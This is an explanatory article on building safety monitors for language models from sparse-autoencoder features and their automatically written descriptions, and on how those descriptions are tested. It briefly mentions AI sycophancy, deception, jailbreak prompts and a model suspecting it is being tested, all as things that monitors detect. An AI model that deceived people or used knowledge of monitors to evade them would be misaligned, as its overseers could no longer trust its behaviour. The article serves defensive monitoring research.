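# Building safety classifiers from automatically labelled interpretability features

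## Features, descriptions, probes and monitors

A safety classifier for a language model detects whether a text, either a user's request or the model's reply, belongs to a category that concerns the developer, such as help with a weapon, an attempted cyberattack or a lie. Many classifiers use only the text. Others use the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes the text. Interpretability researchers study what those numbers represent. Their tools split the numbers into many thousands of signals called features, and a second language model writes a short description of each one. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) quotes several of these descriptions, including "references to debugging processes and tools" and "biographical information about a person". A developer might hope to use a feature described as "instructions for making explosives"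 as a detector with no further work.

A monitor is a classifier that runs on live traffic and flags texts for blocking or review. Developers want monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user. A second language model can do the monitoring, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that this could double the cost if the two models are about equally capable. A small classifier on the main model's internal numbers costs far less, since the model has already computed them. Their team at Google DeepMind built such classifiers to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and used the findings to develop monitors for the public versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. These harmful requests are hard to identify because they look a lot like the everyday requests of people defending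 their own systems.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer, where d is typically in the thousands. Spanioli and David (2026) note in *GateWatch* that the individual entries of an activation rarely correspond to recognisable concepts. The usual explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction in d-dimensional space, and fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Each entry then combines small contributions from many concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from this hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

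Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network, to undo this packing. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z of m numbers, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the vectors e and b. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and a feature fires on a token when its value for that token is above zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, so the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the features that fired, each multiplied by its feature's value.

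Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a great many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using features at all, and the number λ sets the price. A feature with value v costs λv, so using it pays only if it lowers the squared error by more than that. With λ near zero the network can spread each activation over as many features as it likes. With a large λ nearly every entry of z is zero and the reconstruction gets worse. (Templeton and colleagues also multiply each feature's charge by the length of its column in D. Otherwise the network could shrink the values, lengthen the columns to match, and escape the charge with the reconstruction unchanged.)

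As a side effect, this penalty shrinks the values of the features that do fire, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values for each token. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set any value below it to zero. With *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so developers who work with those models don't have to train their own.

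Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

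Researchers disagree about whether that loss matters for detection. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a reconstruction holds strictly less information than the activation, so a classifier built on an SAE has less to work with. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) began *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* from the opposite hunch, that a classifier should need fewer examples to find a concept if a few features already line up with it. Both can be right, because the lost information may matter more when examples are plentiful and the ready-made features may help when examples are scarce. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

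Training rewards good reconstruction from few features, and nothing in the quantity L refers to meaning, so the features come out numbered but unnamed. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish a feature, which is a number that a network computes, from a concept, which is a characteristic that a text has or lacks. A feature is interpretable when its values track whether a single concept is present. The written description is a language model's guess at that concept, based on texts on which the feature fires.

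### Linear probes and pooling

The simplest classifier on an activation is a linear probe. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and compares the sum with a threshold τ:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c, and the probe flags the text if s > τ

The weights come from annotated data, which are example texts marked with the right answer. Logistic regression adjusts the weights so that examples marked harmful score high and those marked harmless score low. A simpler method sets the weights to the average activation of the harmful examples minus the average of the harmless ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the simpler method was better at detecting sycophancy,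 the habit of agreeing with a user against the facts.

An SAE probe uses the same formula with the feature values z in place of x. Researchers usually add a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, and each remaining weight belongs to a feature with a description. A raw-activation probe has thousands of weights on entries of x that nobody can describe.

With both kinds of probe, a text has one activation per token, perhaps thousands in all, but the monitor must produce one answer for the whole text. The step that reduces many values to one is called pooling. Last-token pooling uses only the final token, because the model has by then processed everything before it. Mean pooling averages over all tokens, and maximum pooling keeps the highest score. With SAE features, researchers often take each feature's maximum over the whole text and then apply the probe's weights.

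Averaging scores over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose harmless tokens score −1 and each token in a 20-token harmful passage scores 5. In a 2,000-token text containing that passage, the mean is −0.94, barely different from the −1 of a wholly harmless text, while the maximum is 5. Kramár and colleagues designed probes around the maximum for this reason, after finding that probes built on short texts did badly on long ones. But with the maximum, one token with an unusually high score can get a whole text flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers Anthropic's defences against prompts written to get round a model's safety training, averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that only a consistent run of high scores counts. One of the probes from Kramár and colleagues similarly averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

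### Recall, precision and AUROC

Suppose a detector runs on 1,000 texts, of which 100 contain the concept. The counts are invented.

| | Detector fires | Detector does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contains the concept | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Text lacks the concept | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector fires on 80 of the 100 texts that contain a concept, and on 40 texts that don't. Detector recall is the share of texts containing the concept on which the detector fires, which is 80%. Detector precision is the share of firings that are correct, which is 80 of 120, or about 67%. A monitor misses dangerous texts if its recall is low, and takes up reviewers' time with innocent users if its precision is low. Precision also depends on how common the concept is, so a balanced test set will overstate the precision of a monitor for something rare.

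Raising the threshold usually improves precision, and it can lower recall but never raise it. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every positive above every negative gives 1.0.

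Pooling alone can change this number considerably. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), maximum pooling did worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The researchers fitted their weights at the last token and then applied them at every position, so the drop may only mean that such weights do not carry over to other positions. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested SAE features on prompts about bioweapons. Maximum pooling did better on machine-written test sets, while the last token did better on the set they call "human". They called these findings preliminary and were unsure of the cause. A comparison between SAE probes and raw-activation probes therefore means little unless the pooling was chosen equally well for both.

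AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how well a monitor performs at the threshold it has to use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to two of its successors. But a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and in an independent set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

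### Three ways to build a monitor

A developer who has an SAE and descriptions of its features can search the descriptions. The public website Neuronpedia has such a search, and *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) used it to find features for biosecurity and cybersecurity hazards without any examples of hazardous text. The paper aimed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but a monitor could use the same features by flagging any text on which one of them fires. The biology features found this way had descriptions such as "cellular functions" and "genetics". If these descriptions are accurate, the monitor would also flag a lot of harmless text, such as biology homework.

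The alternative is to collect annotated data first and use it to choose the features. Spanioli and David rank features by the difference between the share of positive examples and the share of negative examples on which each feature fires. Kantamneni and colleagues rank features by the difference in their average value between positive and negative examples, keep the top few, and fit a logistic regression on those. With either method, a person can look up the descriptions after the features are chosen.

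The developer can instead train a probe on raw activations. This also needs annotated data, but it doesn't need an SAE's dictionary of features or descriptions of them.

Some classifiers use both feature descriptions and annotated data. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) set out to detect machine-written text. They discarded every feature whose description did poorly in an automatic test, then used annotated data to fit a logistic regression to the rest.

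### What the descriptions promise

The first attraction of descriptions is that they might make it possible to build a detector without annotated data, which would be valuable for dangers so new or rare that nobody has a stock of examples. Suitable features seem to exist. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, security holes in code and making bioweapons. They also warned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. A monitor built on a feature that fires on any discussion of lying would flag a detective story, and it might miss cases where the model itself is deceiving someone.

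The other attraction is that people can inspect the classifier's decisions. Dugan and colleagues have in mind a teacher or compliance officer who must defend an accusation, and their system explains each verdict by listing the features that contributed most, with their descriptions. Bricken and colleagues went further and drew a small decision tree for bioweapons prompts. Its three features fire on mentions of dangerous pathogens, on how to turn something into an aerosol, and on how to keep a pathogen viable. A reader can follow the tree's logic and dispute it, but their decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

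Both attractions depend on the descriptions being right, and evidence that SAE features make good classifier inputs does not show that their descriptions are true. Spanioli and David's system chooses features from annotated data and attaches the Neuronpedia descriptions afterwards, so randomly shuffling the descriptions would not change its accuracy. Nor does a true description make a feature useful for classification. A feature that fires on every mention of a pathogen and on nothing else would have a perfectly true description, "mentions of pathogens", but on its own it would make a very poor bioweapons monitor.

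Checking a feature's description and checking a classifier require different tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis and ask whether it predicts when the feature fires on unseen texts, including texts that resemble examples of the concept but lack it. For a classifier, they ask for results on held-out data against a sensible baseline, which for an SAE probe means a raw-activation probe given the same information. A monitor built by searching descriptions has to pass both tests. A monitor built from annotated data can flag the right texts even if its feature descriptions are wrong, but then the person inspecting it reads a false explanation of why it flags them.

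## How a feature gets its written description

No team of people could read examples for millions of SAE features. The standard solution is to show a language model, called the explainer, texts on which a feature fires and ask it what the texts have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, trace this approach to 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. A neuron is one of the model's own internal units, whereas an SAE has to learn its features.

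### From corpus to phrase

Suppose feature 4127 of an SAE fires mainly on text about disabling a safeguard. The feature and its numbers are invented, but the steps for describing it are the usual ones.

First, the researcher runs a corpus through the model and the SAE and records the feature's value at every token. These corpora can be small. Neuronpedia's entry for one feature of Llama 3.1 8B lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A context that comes up once in ten million tokens has only about a 27% chance of appearing in a corpus of that size. Suppose feature 4127 also fires on instructions for switching off a server's audit logs, but the corpus has no such text. The explainer then has no evidence of this. This is a problem for safety work, because the texts of most interest may be very rare in an ordinary web corpus.

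On this corpus the feature fires in 200 passages:

| Highest value in the passage | Passages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 12 | Taking the battery out of a smoke alarm |
| 10 to 30 | 68 | Removing machine guards or switching off antivirus software (48); militias laying down their weapons (20) |
| Above 0, below 10 | 120 | No clear pattern |

Next, the researcher chooses which passages to show the explainer. The ten passages that activate the feature most strongly are all about smoke alarms. A random sample of forty would contain about two passages on smoke alarms, fourteen from the middle range and twenty-four with no clear pattern. A compromise is to take equal numbers from each range of values.

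In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, compared several ways of sampling the passages used to write a feature's description. Descriptions written only from passages where the feature fires most strongly were narrow. Those written from the whole range of firing strengths were better at predicting which texts the feature fires on, though the test texts also came from the whole range, which favoured these descriptions. Including weak firings also has a drawback, because they tend to be less related to what the feature mainly represents.

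The better sample for a monitor depends on its threshold. If the monitor flags only values above 30, a description based on the top ten passages accurately describes what it flags. If it flags any value above zero, the same description fits 12 of 200 passages.

The researcher then marks the tokens on which the feature fired. EleutherAI puts them between delimiters, which for feature 4127 would give "He took the battery out of the <<smoke alarm>> before frying the fish." The 2023 format instead listed every token with its value beside it. Delimiters are easier to read, but they don't show how strongly the feature fired unless the researcher adds the values. The explainer may also see very little context. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* description method shows 24 tokens around the point where the feature is strongest. A window that short may not show whether the passage recommends disabling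 the alarm or warns against it.

In the basic version of the pipeline, the explainer then has to find the pattern using only texts on which the feature fires. It isn't given the passages about buying or installing a smoke alarm on which feature 4127 stays at zero, so it has to guess where the concept ends. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" would be too broad, and "stop after don't" would be too narrow. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a description as weakly supported if its only evidence is a selection of texts on which the feature fires.

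Finally, the pipeline stores one short phrase. The explainer might write "removing batteries from smoke alarms" if it sees the top ten passages, or "disabling safety devices" if it sees a wider sample. Neither phrase covers the militias, who account for a tenth of the passages. Some descriptions are even shorter. Neuronpedia describes one feature of Gemma 2 2B with the single word "explains". Someone who reads only the phrase can't tell whether it fits nearly all of the feature's firings or just the strongest few.

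Describing features automatically is cheap. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. Those prices are now out of date. Most of the saving came from cheaper tests, known as detection and fuzzing, because testing had been the main expense. At Claude's prices, writing a million descriptions cost about $3,400, while testing them by the older method, in which a model predicts the feature's value token by token, cost about $96,000.

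### What the feature does to the output

A feature also affects what the model writes next. Suppose feature 4127 makes the words "unnoticed" and "undetected" more likely. The passages would not show this effect to the explainer.

Some features can be understood only through their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that fired on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with no visible connection. Llama 3, which was writing the descriptions, could not find a pattern in them. Given a list of the tokens the feature promoted most, which were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants, it could identify the theme as female pronouns.

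Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways of writing descriptions from the output side. The first takes the feature's direction v and passes it through the final step that the model uses to turn activations into scores for possible next tokens:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here W is the matrix that the model uses for this step, LayerNorm is a rescaling applied just before that step, and w has one score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no corpus. The second method measures the effect directly by running the model on 32 short random prompts, then running it on them again with the feature forced to a high value. The explainer receives the tokens whose scores changed most.

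The researchers tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should make the feature fire and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average value was higher on the first five. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three batches of text matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

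Descriptions based on firing texts did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually worked better than giving it either alone. For Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests.

EleutherAI, by contrast, had found that giving the explainer extra information, such as the promoted tokens, had no significant benefit and sometimes made descriptions vaguer. But EleutherAI's scores measure only how well a description predicts where a feature fires, so a description could not score higher for correctly explaining the feature's effect on the output. Neuronpedia still added the promoted tokens to its newer method, reasoning that they often indicate what a feature is about.

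A feature's input-based and output-based descriptions can differ a lot. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2, using only descriptions that had passed the tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one, in another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear connection. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". For monitoring, the input-based description has to come first, because a developer who searched for "war" and found this feature by its output-based description would end up with a detector for business news.

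Output-based descriptions can also help with features that never fire on the corpus, which made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs. The researchers used the promoted tokens to construct 1,600 prompts for each silent feature. At least one prompt made the feature fire for 62% of the silent features in SAEs trained on the activation passed from layer to layer, but for only 9% in SAEs trained on the output of the MLP, one component within a layer. In nearly three quarters of the successes, the successful prompt was a start-of-text marker followed by one token. These results show that the features can fire, but not that they fire on text a person would write.

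### Several descriptions for one feature

With only one phrase per feature, the description was bound to leave out the militias. To avoid this, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by the feature's average value, groups them into five clusters by similarity of meaning, and has the explainer describe each cluster separately. Feature 4127 might then get one description for smoke alarms, another for antivirus software and another for disarmament. If a feature has only one meaning, the five descriptions should be nearly the same.

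The researchers score a description by having a language model write texts that match it, then calculating how well the feature's value separates these from control texts. On neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.64 for the single description from the 2023 method. This comparison favours PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat one. The best of five descriptions taken at random from other features scored 0.65, so the fairer comparison is 0.85 against 0.65, which is still a large improvement.

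The improvement did not carry over to SAE features. PRISM's best description scored 0.54 on Gemma 2's features, and a combined description from Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored 0.58. Both scored 0.57 on GPT-2 Small's features. All of these scores are close to what guessing would get. PRISM's five descriptions were more alike for the Gemma features than for anything else in the study, so there may have been fewer separate meanings to find. Another possible reason is that PRISM ranks excerpts by the average value over 512 tokens, which may suit neurons better than features that fire on only a word or two.

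### Testing a description and revising it

A human researcher who suspected that feature 4127 was about smoke alarms would test the idea on new sentences. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this process. An explainer reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. It then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and the system measures the feature's value on that sentence. A language model uses the result to decide whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, refine it or try another test. The final description combines the accepted hypotheses and can cover more than one meaning.

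Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3 4B as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When SAGE tested the feature on "won't" and "don't", its activation stayed at zero. The feature instead responded to the ending of "can't". In another case, SAGE confirmed that a feature for locks in computer code did not respond to a sentence about locking a door.

To measure what they call generative accuracy, Han and colleagues had a language model write sentences from each description. The score is the share of sentences that push the feature above half its highest value in the original ten texts. At one layer of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, SAGE raised this score from 0.12 to 0.67. The gains at the other layers were smaller, for example from 0.09 to 0.28 in Qwen3 4B and from 0.75 to 0.97 in Gemma 2 2B. Both sets of descriptions came from the same explainer, GPT-5, so the gains come from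 the testing. But SAGE revises its descriptions using a procedure much like the generative accuracy test. On a different test, predicting the feature's values on unseen texts, the correlation rose by at most 0.18 and did not rise at one layer. The study covered 120 features, ten from each of twelve layers.

Running this loop on millions of features would be expensive. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use similar feedback to train the explainer itself. Their explainer is a version of the model under study, and it receives the feature's direction instead of example texts. They add this direction v to the explainer's activation h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

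h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) v

The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes several candidate descriptions for each new feature, and another model writes texts to match each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest value the feature reaches on its texts. Training makes the best candidate more likely and a plausible but lower-scoring one less likely. The researchers repeat the process with the improved explainer.

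The next table shows generative accuracy (%) at the first of the two layers tested in each model. Neuronpedia's default explainer here was GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Neuronpedia, default | Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |

In the two smaller models, using a stronger explainer with no special training produces most of the improvement. SAEExplainer has a clearer advantage in distinguishing features from one another. It gave near-identical descriptions to features with very different directions 3.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default and 6.7% with Claude. For example, the default described one Gemma feature as general web development and programming syntax, while SAEExplainer identified it as the Dart programming language.

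One example also confirms the worry that a small corpus can miss the texts that activate a feature most strongly. SAEExplainer described a Llama feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text written from that description produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a maximum of 3.0 in Neuronpedia's records.

Generative accuracy is close to a detector's recall on machine-written text at a fairly high threshold. The default descriptions of Gemma 2 9B features score 21%, so a developer who chose a feature by its description and set the threshold at half the maximum activation could expect to miss about four in five of the texts the description seemed to cover. Neither generative accuracy nor the reward that trains SAEExplainer measures precision, so a description that names one reliable trigger can score perfectly even if the feature fires on many other things.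 A better description can show that a feature is unsuitable, but it doesn't change the feature. For example, a developer looking for a detector of negative contractions would learn from SAGE that the "can't" feature isn't one.

### Where developers get descriptions now

Few developers need to run any of this themselves. Neuronpedia's search covers 50 million features and ranks them by how similar their descriptions are to a query. The site also hosts the demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, in which McDougall and colleagues explore safety-relevant features of Gemma 3 27B. One feature in the release is described as "Online scams and fraudulent emails". The announcement by McDougall and colleagues shows it firing on "Nigerian Prince" but also on "spot a scam". The description is fair, but the feature evidently responds to advice about scams as well as to scams.

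The stored descriptions vary in quality because they come from different methods and explainers. GPT-4o mini wrote some of the older ones in the 2023 format. A newer Neuronpedia method, *np_acts-logits-general*, uses a stronger model with fewer instructions to write a short description. Neuronpedia acknowledges that automatic descriptions are often wrong. An entry can list its method and explainer, which are worth checking before relying on the description, since changing only the explainer nearly doubled generative accuracy for Gemma 2 9B.

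### Neurons and whole activations

Some researchers now use a model's own neurons instead of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can be as sparse a set of units as SAE features, which removes one reason for training an SAE. Neurons still need descriptions, and the methods for writing them resemble those for features. *ADAG* (2026) gives each neuron one description for the texts that trigger it and another for the continuations it contributes to. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates a neuron's meanings and refines each description by testing it. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes small groups of neurons and shows the explainer how the model's predictions change when a group is removed.

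A natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The text often contains false details, such as the name of a king whom the input passage never mentions, but its general themes are more reliable.

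This gives a monitor no feature to put a threshold on, so something else has to read the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, so they generated explanations at 50 tokens of each transcript and had another language model grade them. They flagged a transcript if the grader found signs of this suspicion in any of the 50 explanations. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

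## How descriptions are scored and what the scores establish

A developer who searches for a feature sees a description such as "disabling safety devices" and has to decide whether to trust it. To help, researchers have another language model, the scorer, test each description and give it a numerical score. Most of the tests check whether a reader who knows only the description could tell which texts make the feature fire.

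### Predicting where a feature fires

The oldest test is simulation, from the 2023 work on GPT-2's neurons. The scorer reads a description and a text, then guesses how strongly the feature fires on each token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true values, so a perfect simulation scores 1 and random guesses score about 0. If the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 30, and the scorer guesses 0, 0, 2 and 8, the correlation is still 0.97, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

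Two tests that take less compute, detection and fuzzing, require only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads a mix of texts and decides which of them make the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the tokens on which the feature fired or random ones. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) interpret a high detection score with a low fuzzing score as a sign that the explainer understood the general context but missed a pattern in the words.

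The embedding test needs no scorer. A small model turns the description and each text into vectors that represent their meaning. The score is the chance that a text on which the feature fires lies closer to the description than a text on which it doesn't. The test works better for features that respond to a topic than for those that respond to a single word or suffix, because the vector represents the whole text.

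When a description does badly on any of these tests, the explainer may have missed the pattern or the feature may have no pattern to find. To separate the two cases, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the description from the test. In its method, called intruder detection, a judge reads five short texts and has to pick the odd one out. The feature fires with similar strength on four of them and does not fire on the fifth.

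| Test | What the judge receives | What it decides | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Description, text | How strongly the feature fires on each token | 0 (correlation) |
| Detection | Description, texts | Whether the feature fires anywhere in each text | 0.5 (AUROC) |
| Fuzzing | Description, texts with marked tokens | Whether the feature fired on the marked tokens | 0.5 (AUROC) |
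| Embedding | No judge; vectors for the description and texts | Nothing; the score compares distances | 0.5 (AUROC) |
| Intruder detection | Five texts, no description | Which text is the odd one out | 20% (accuracy) |

Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 56 features of a small language model and were right 65% of the time, or 78% when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of the feature's firings. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores for the features correlated with the human ones at 0.85 but were usually lower. So most of these features had a pattern that a person could see, and a bad description of one of them would be a failure of the explainer. However, the sample is small, and the people who took the test had also designed it.

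### Why random negatives are too easy

Detection requires negative examples, which are texts that do not activate the feature. Researchers usually draw these at random from a corpus, which makes it hard to identify a description that is too broad.

The invented feature 4127 fires on passages about taking the battery out of a smoke alarm but not on passages about buying or installing one. Suppose the explainer describes it as "smoke alarms and other safety devices". The scorer reads ten passages on which the feature fires and ten on which it doesn't, and answers yes whenever a passage fits the description. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of the scorer's accuracy on the first ten passages and its accuracy on the other ten.

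| Source of the ten negatives | "Yes" on the positives | "Yes" on the negatives | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Passages about installing and testing smoke alarms | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.5 |

The same description gets a perfect score with random negatives and does no better than chance with similar ones. If one web text in a thousand mentions a safety device, there is a 99% chance that none of ten random negatives does, so the test almost never includes a passage that could reveal the mistake. If one in twenty texts about safety devices concerns disabling them, a developer who trusted the description and used the feature to find all texts about safety devices would get a recall of at most 5%, because the feature fires only on the texts about disabling them.

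A detection test can also miss that a description is too narrow if it takes its positives from the feature's strongest firings. "Removing batteries from smoke alarms" would pass such a test, although it fits only 12 of the 200 passages on which feature 4127 fires. Intruder detection has a similar limit because the odd text is usually about an unrelated subject. A judge can pick out a football report from four passages on smoke alarms without knowing whether the feature is about smoke alarms in general or only about disabling them.

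### FADE's four measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine four measures so that different faults show up in different places.

Clarity is close to PRISM's score: it measures how well the feature's value separates machine-written examples of the description from random natural texts. The score is

G = |2 × AUROC − 1|

so guessing gives about 0 and complete separation gives 1. Responsiveness uses the same formula but only natural texts, some with the feature's highest values and some with lower ones. A language model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it contains the concept, and the researchers discard the texts rated 1.

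Purity uses the same ratings to check whether the feature's strong firings are exclusive to the concept. The researchers sort the texts by the feature's value and lower a threshold one text at a time. At each step j, they record the recall r and the precision p of the feature as a detector:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

If the sorted list runs concept, other, concept, other, then recall rises by 1/2 at the first text, where precision is 1, and by another 1/2 at the third, where precision is 2/3. The purity is therefore (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 2/3), or about 0.83. Random sorting gives a purity roughly equal to the share of texts that contain the concept, here 0.5, so the chance level changes with that share.

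Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the output. The researchers set the feature to various strengths while the model writes and record how often the concept appears. The score is the gain at the best strength, compared with the feature switched off, divided by the largest possible gain. If the concept appears in 5% of outputs with the feature off and 24% at the best strength, the score is (0.24 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or 0.2. Faithfulness matters least for a monitor, which reads features without changing them.

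Clarity can reveal a description that is too broad. One feature in the study fires on the idiom of having something "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the texts that make it fire strongly do mention a belt of some kind. Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts writes mostly about clothing. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features like this, whose descriptions were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce texts that make the features fire.

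The next table shows average scores across 1,000 random features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers produced the *FADE* descriptions with their own version of the usual pipeline.

| Descriptions | SAE size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
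| *FADE* | 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| *FADE* | 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

A clarity of 0.43 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72, and 0.29 to about 0.65. Clarity matters in particular to a developer who searches by description, because they expect texts about a concept to make the matching feature fire. Clarity was lower in the larger SAE. The researchers suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes each concept harder to describe exactly.

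A good simulation score doesn't guarantee good results on the other measures. Researchers selected the 10% with the best simulation scores from a sample of published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. These were barely better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. The model that wrote the descriptions had been trained on descriptions that scored well in simulation, which may explain these results.

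*FADE* still depends on a language model's ratings, which in the study came mostly from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, but on only 79% of those that GPT-4o rated as clearly containing it.

### Scores for a model with random weights

Descriptions of an SAE's features can score well even when the underlying model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on the original and the randomised models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

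In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the randomised versions did noticeably worse. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that repeated tokens had different vectors. Scores then fell to about the level of guessing, so the test can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

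A likely explanation is that a random network still processes a given word in much the same way each time. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on "battery", and "the word battery" is a true description of it. Consistent with this, the randomised models' features tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, while the trained models' features fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers.

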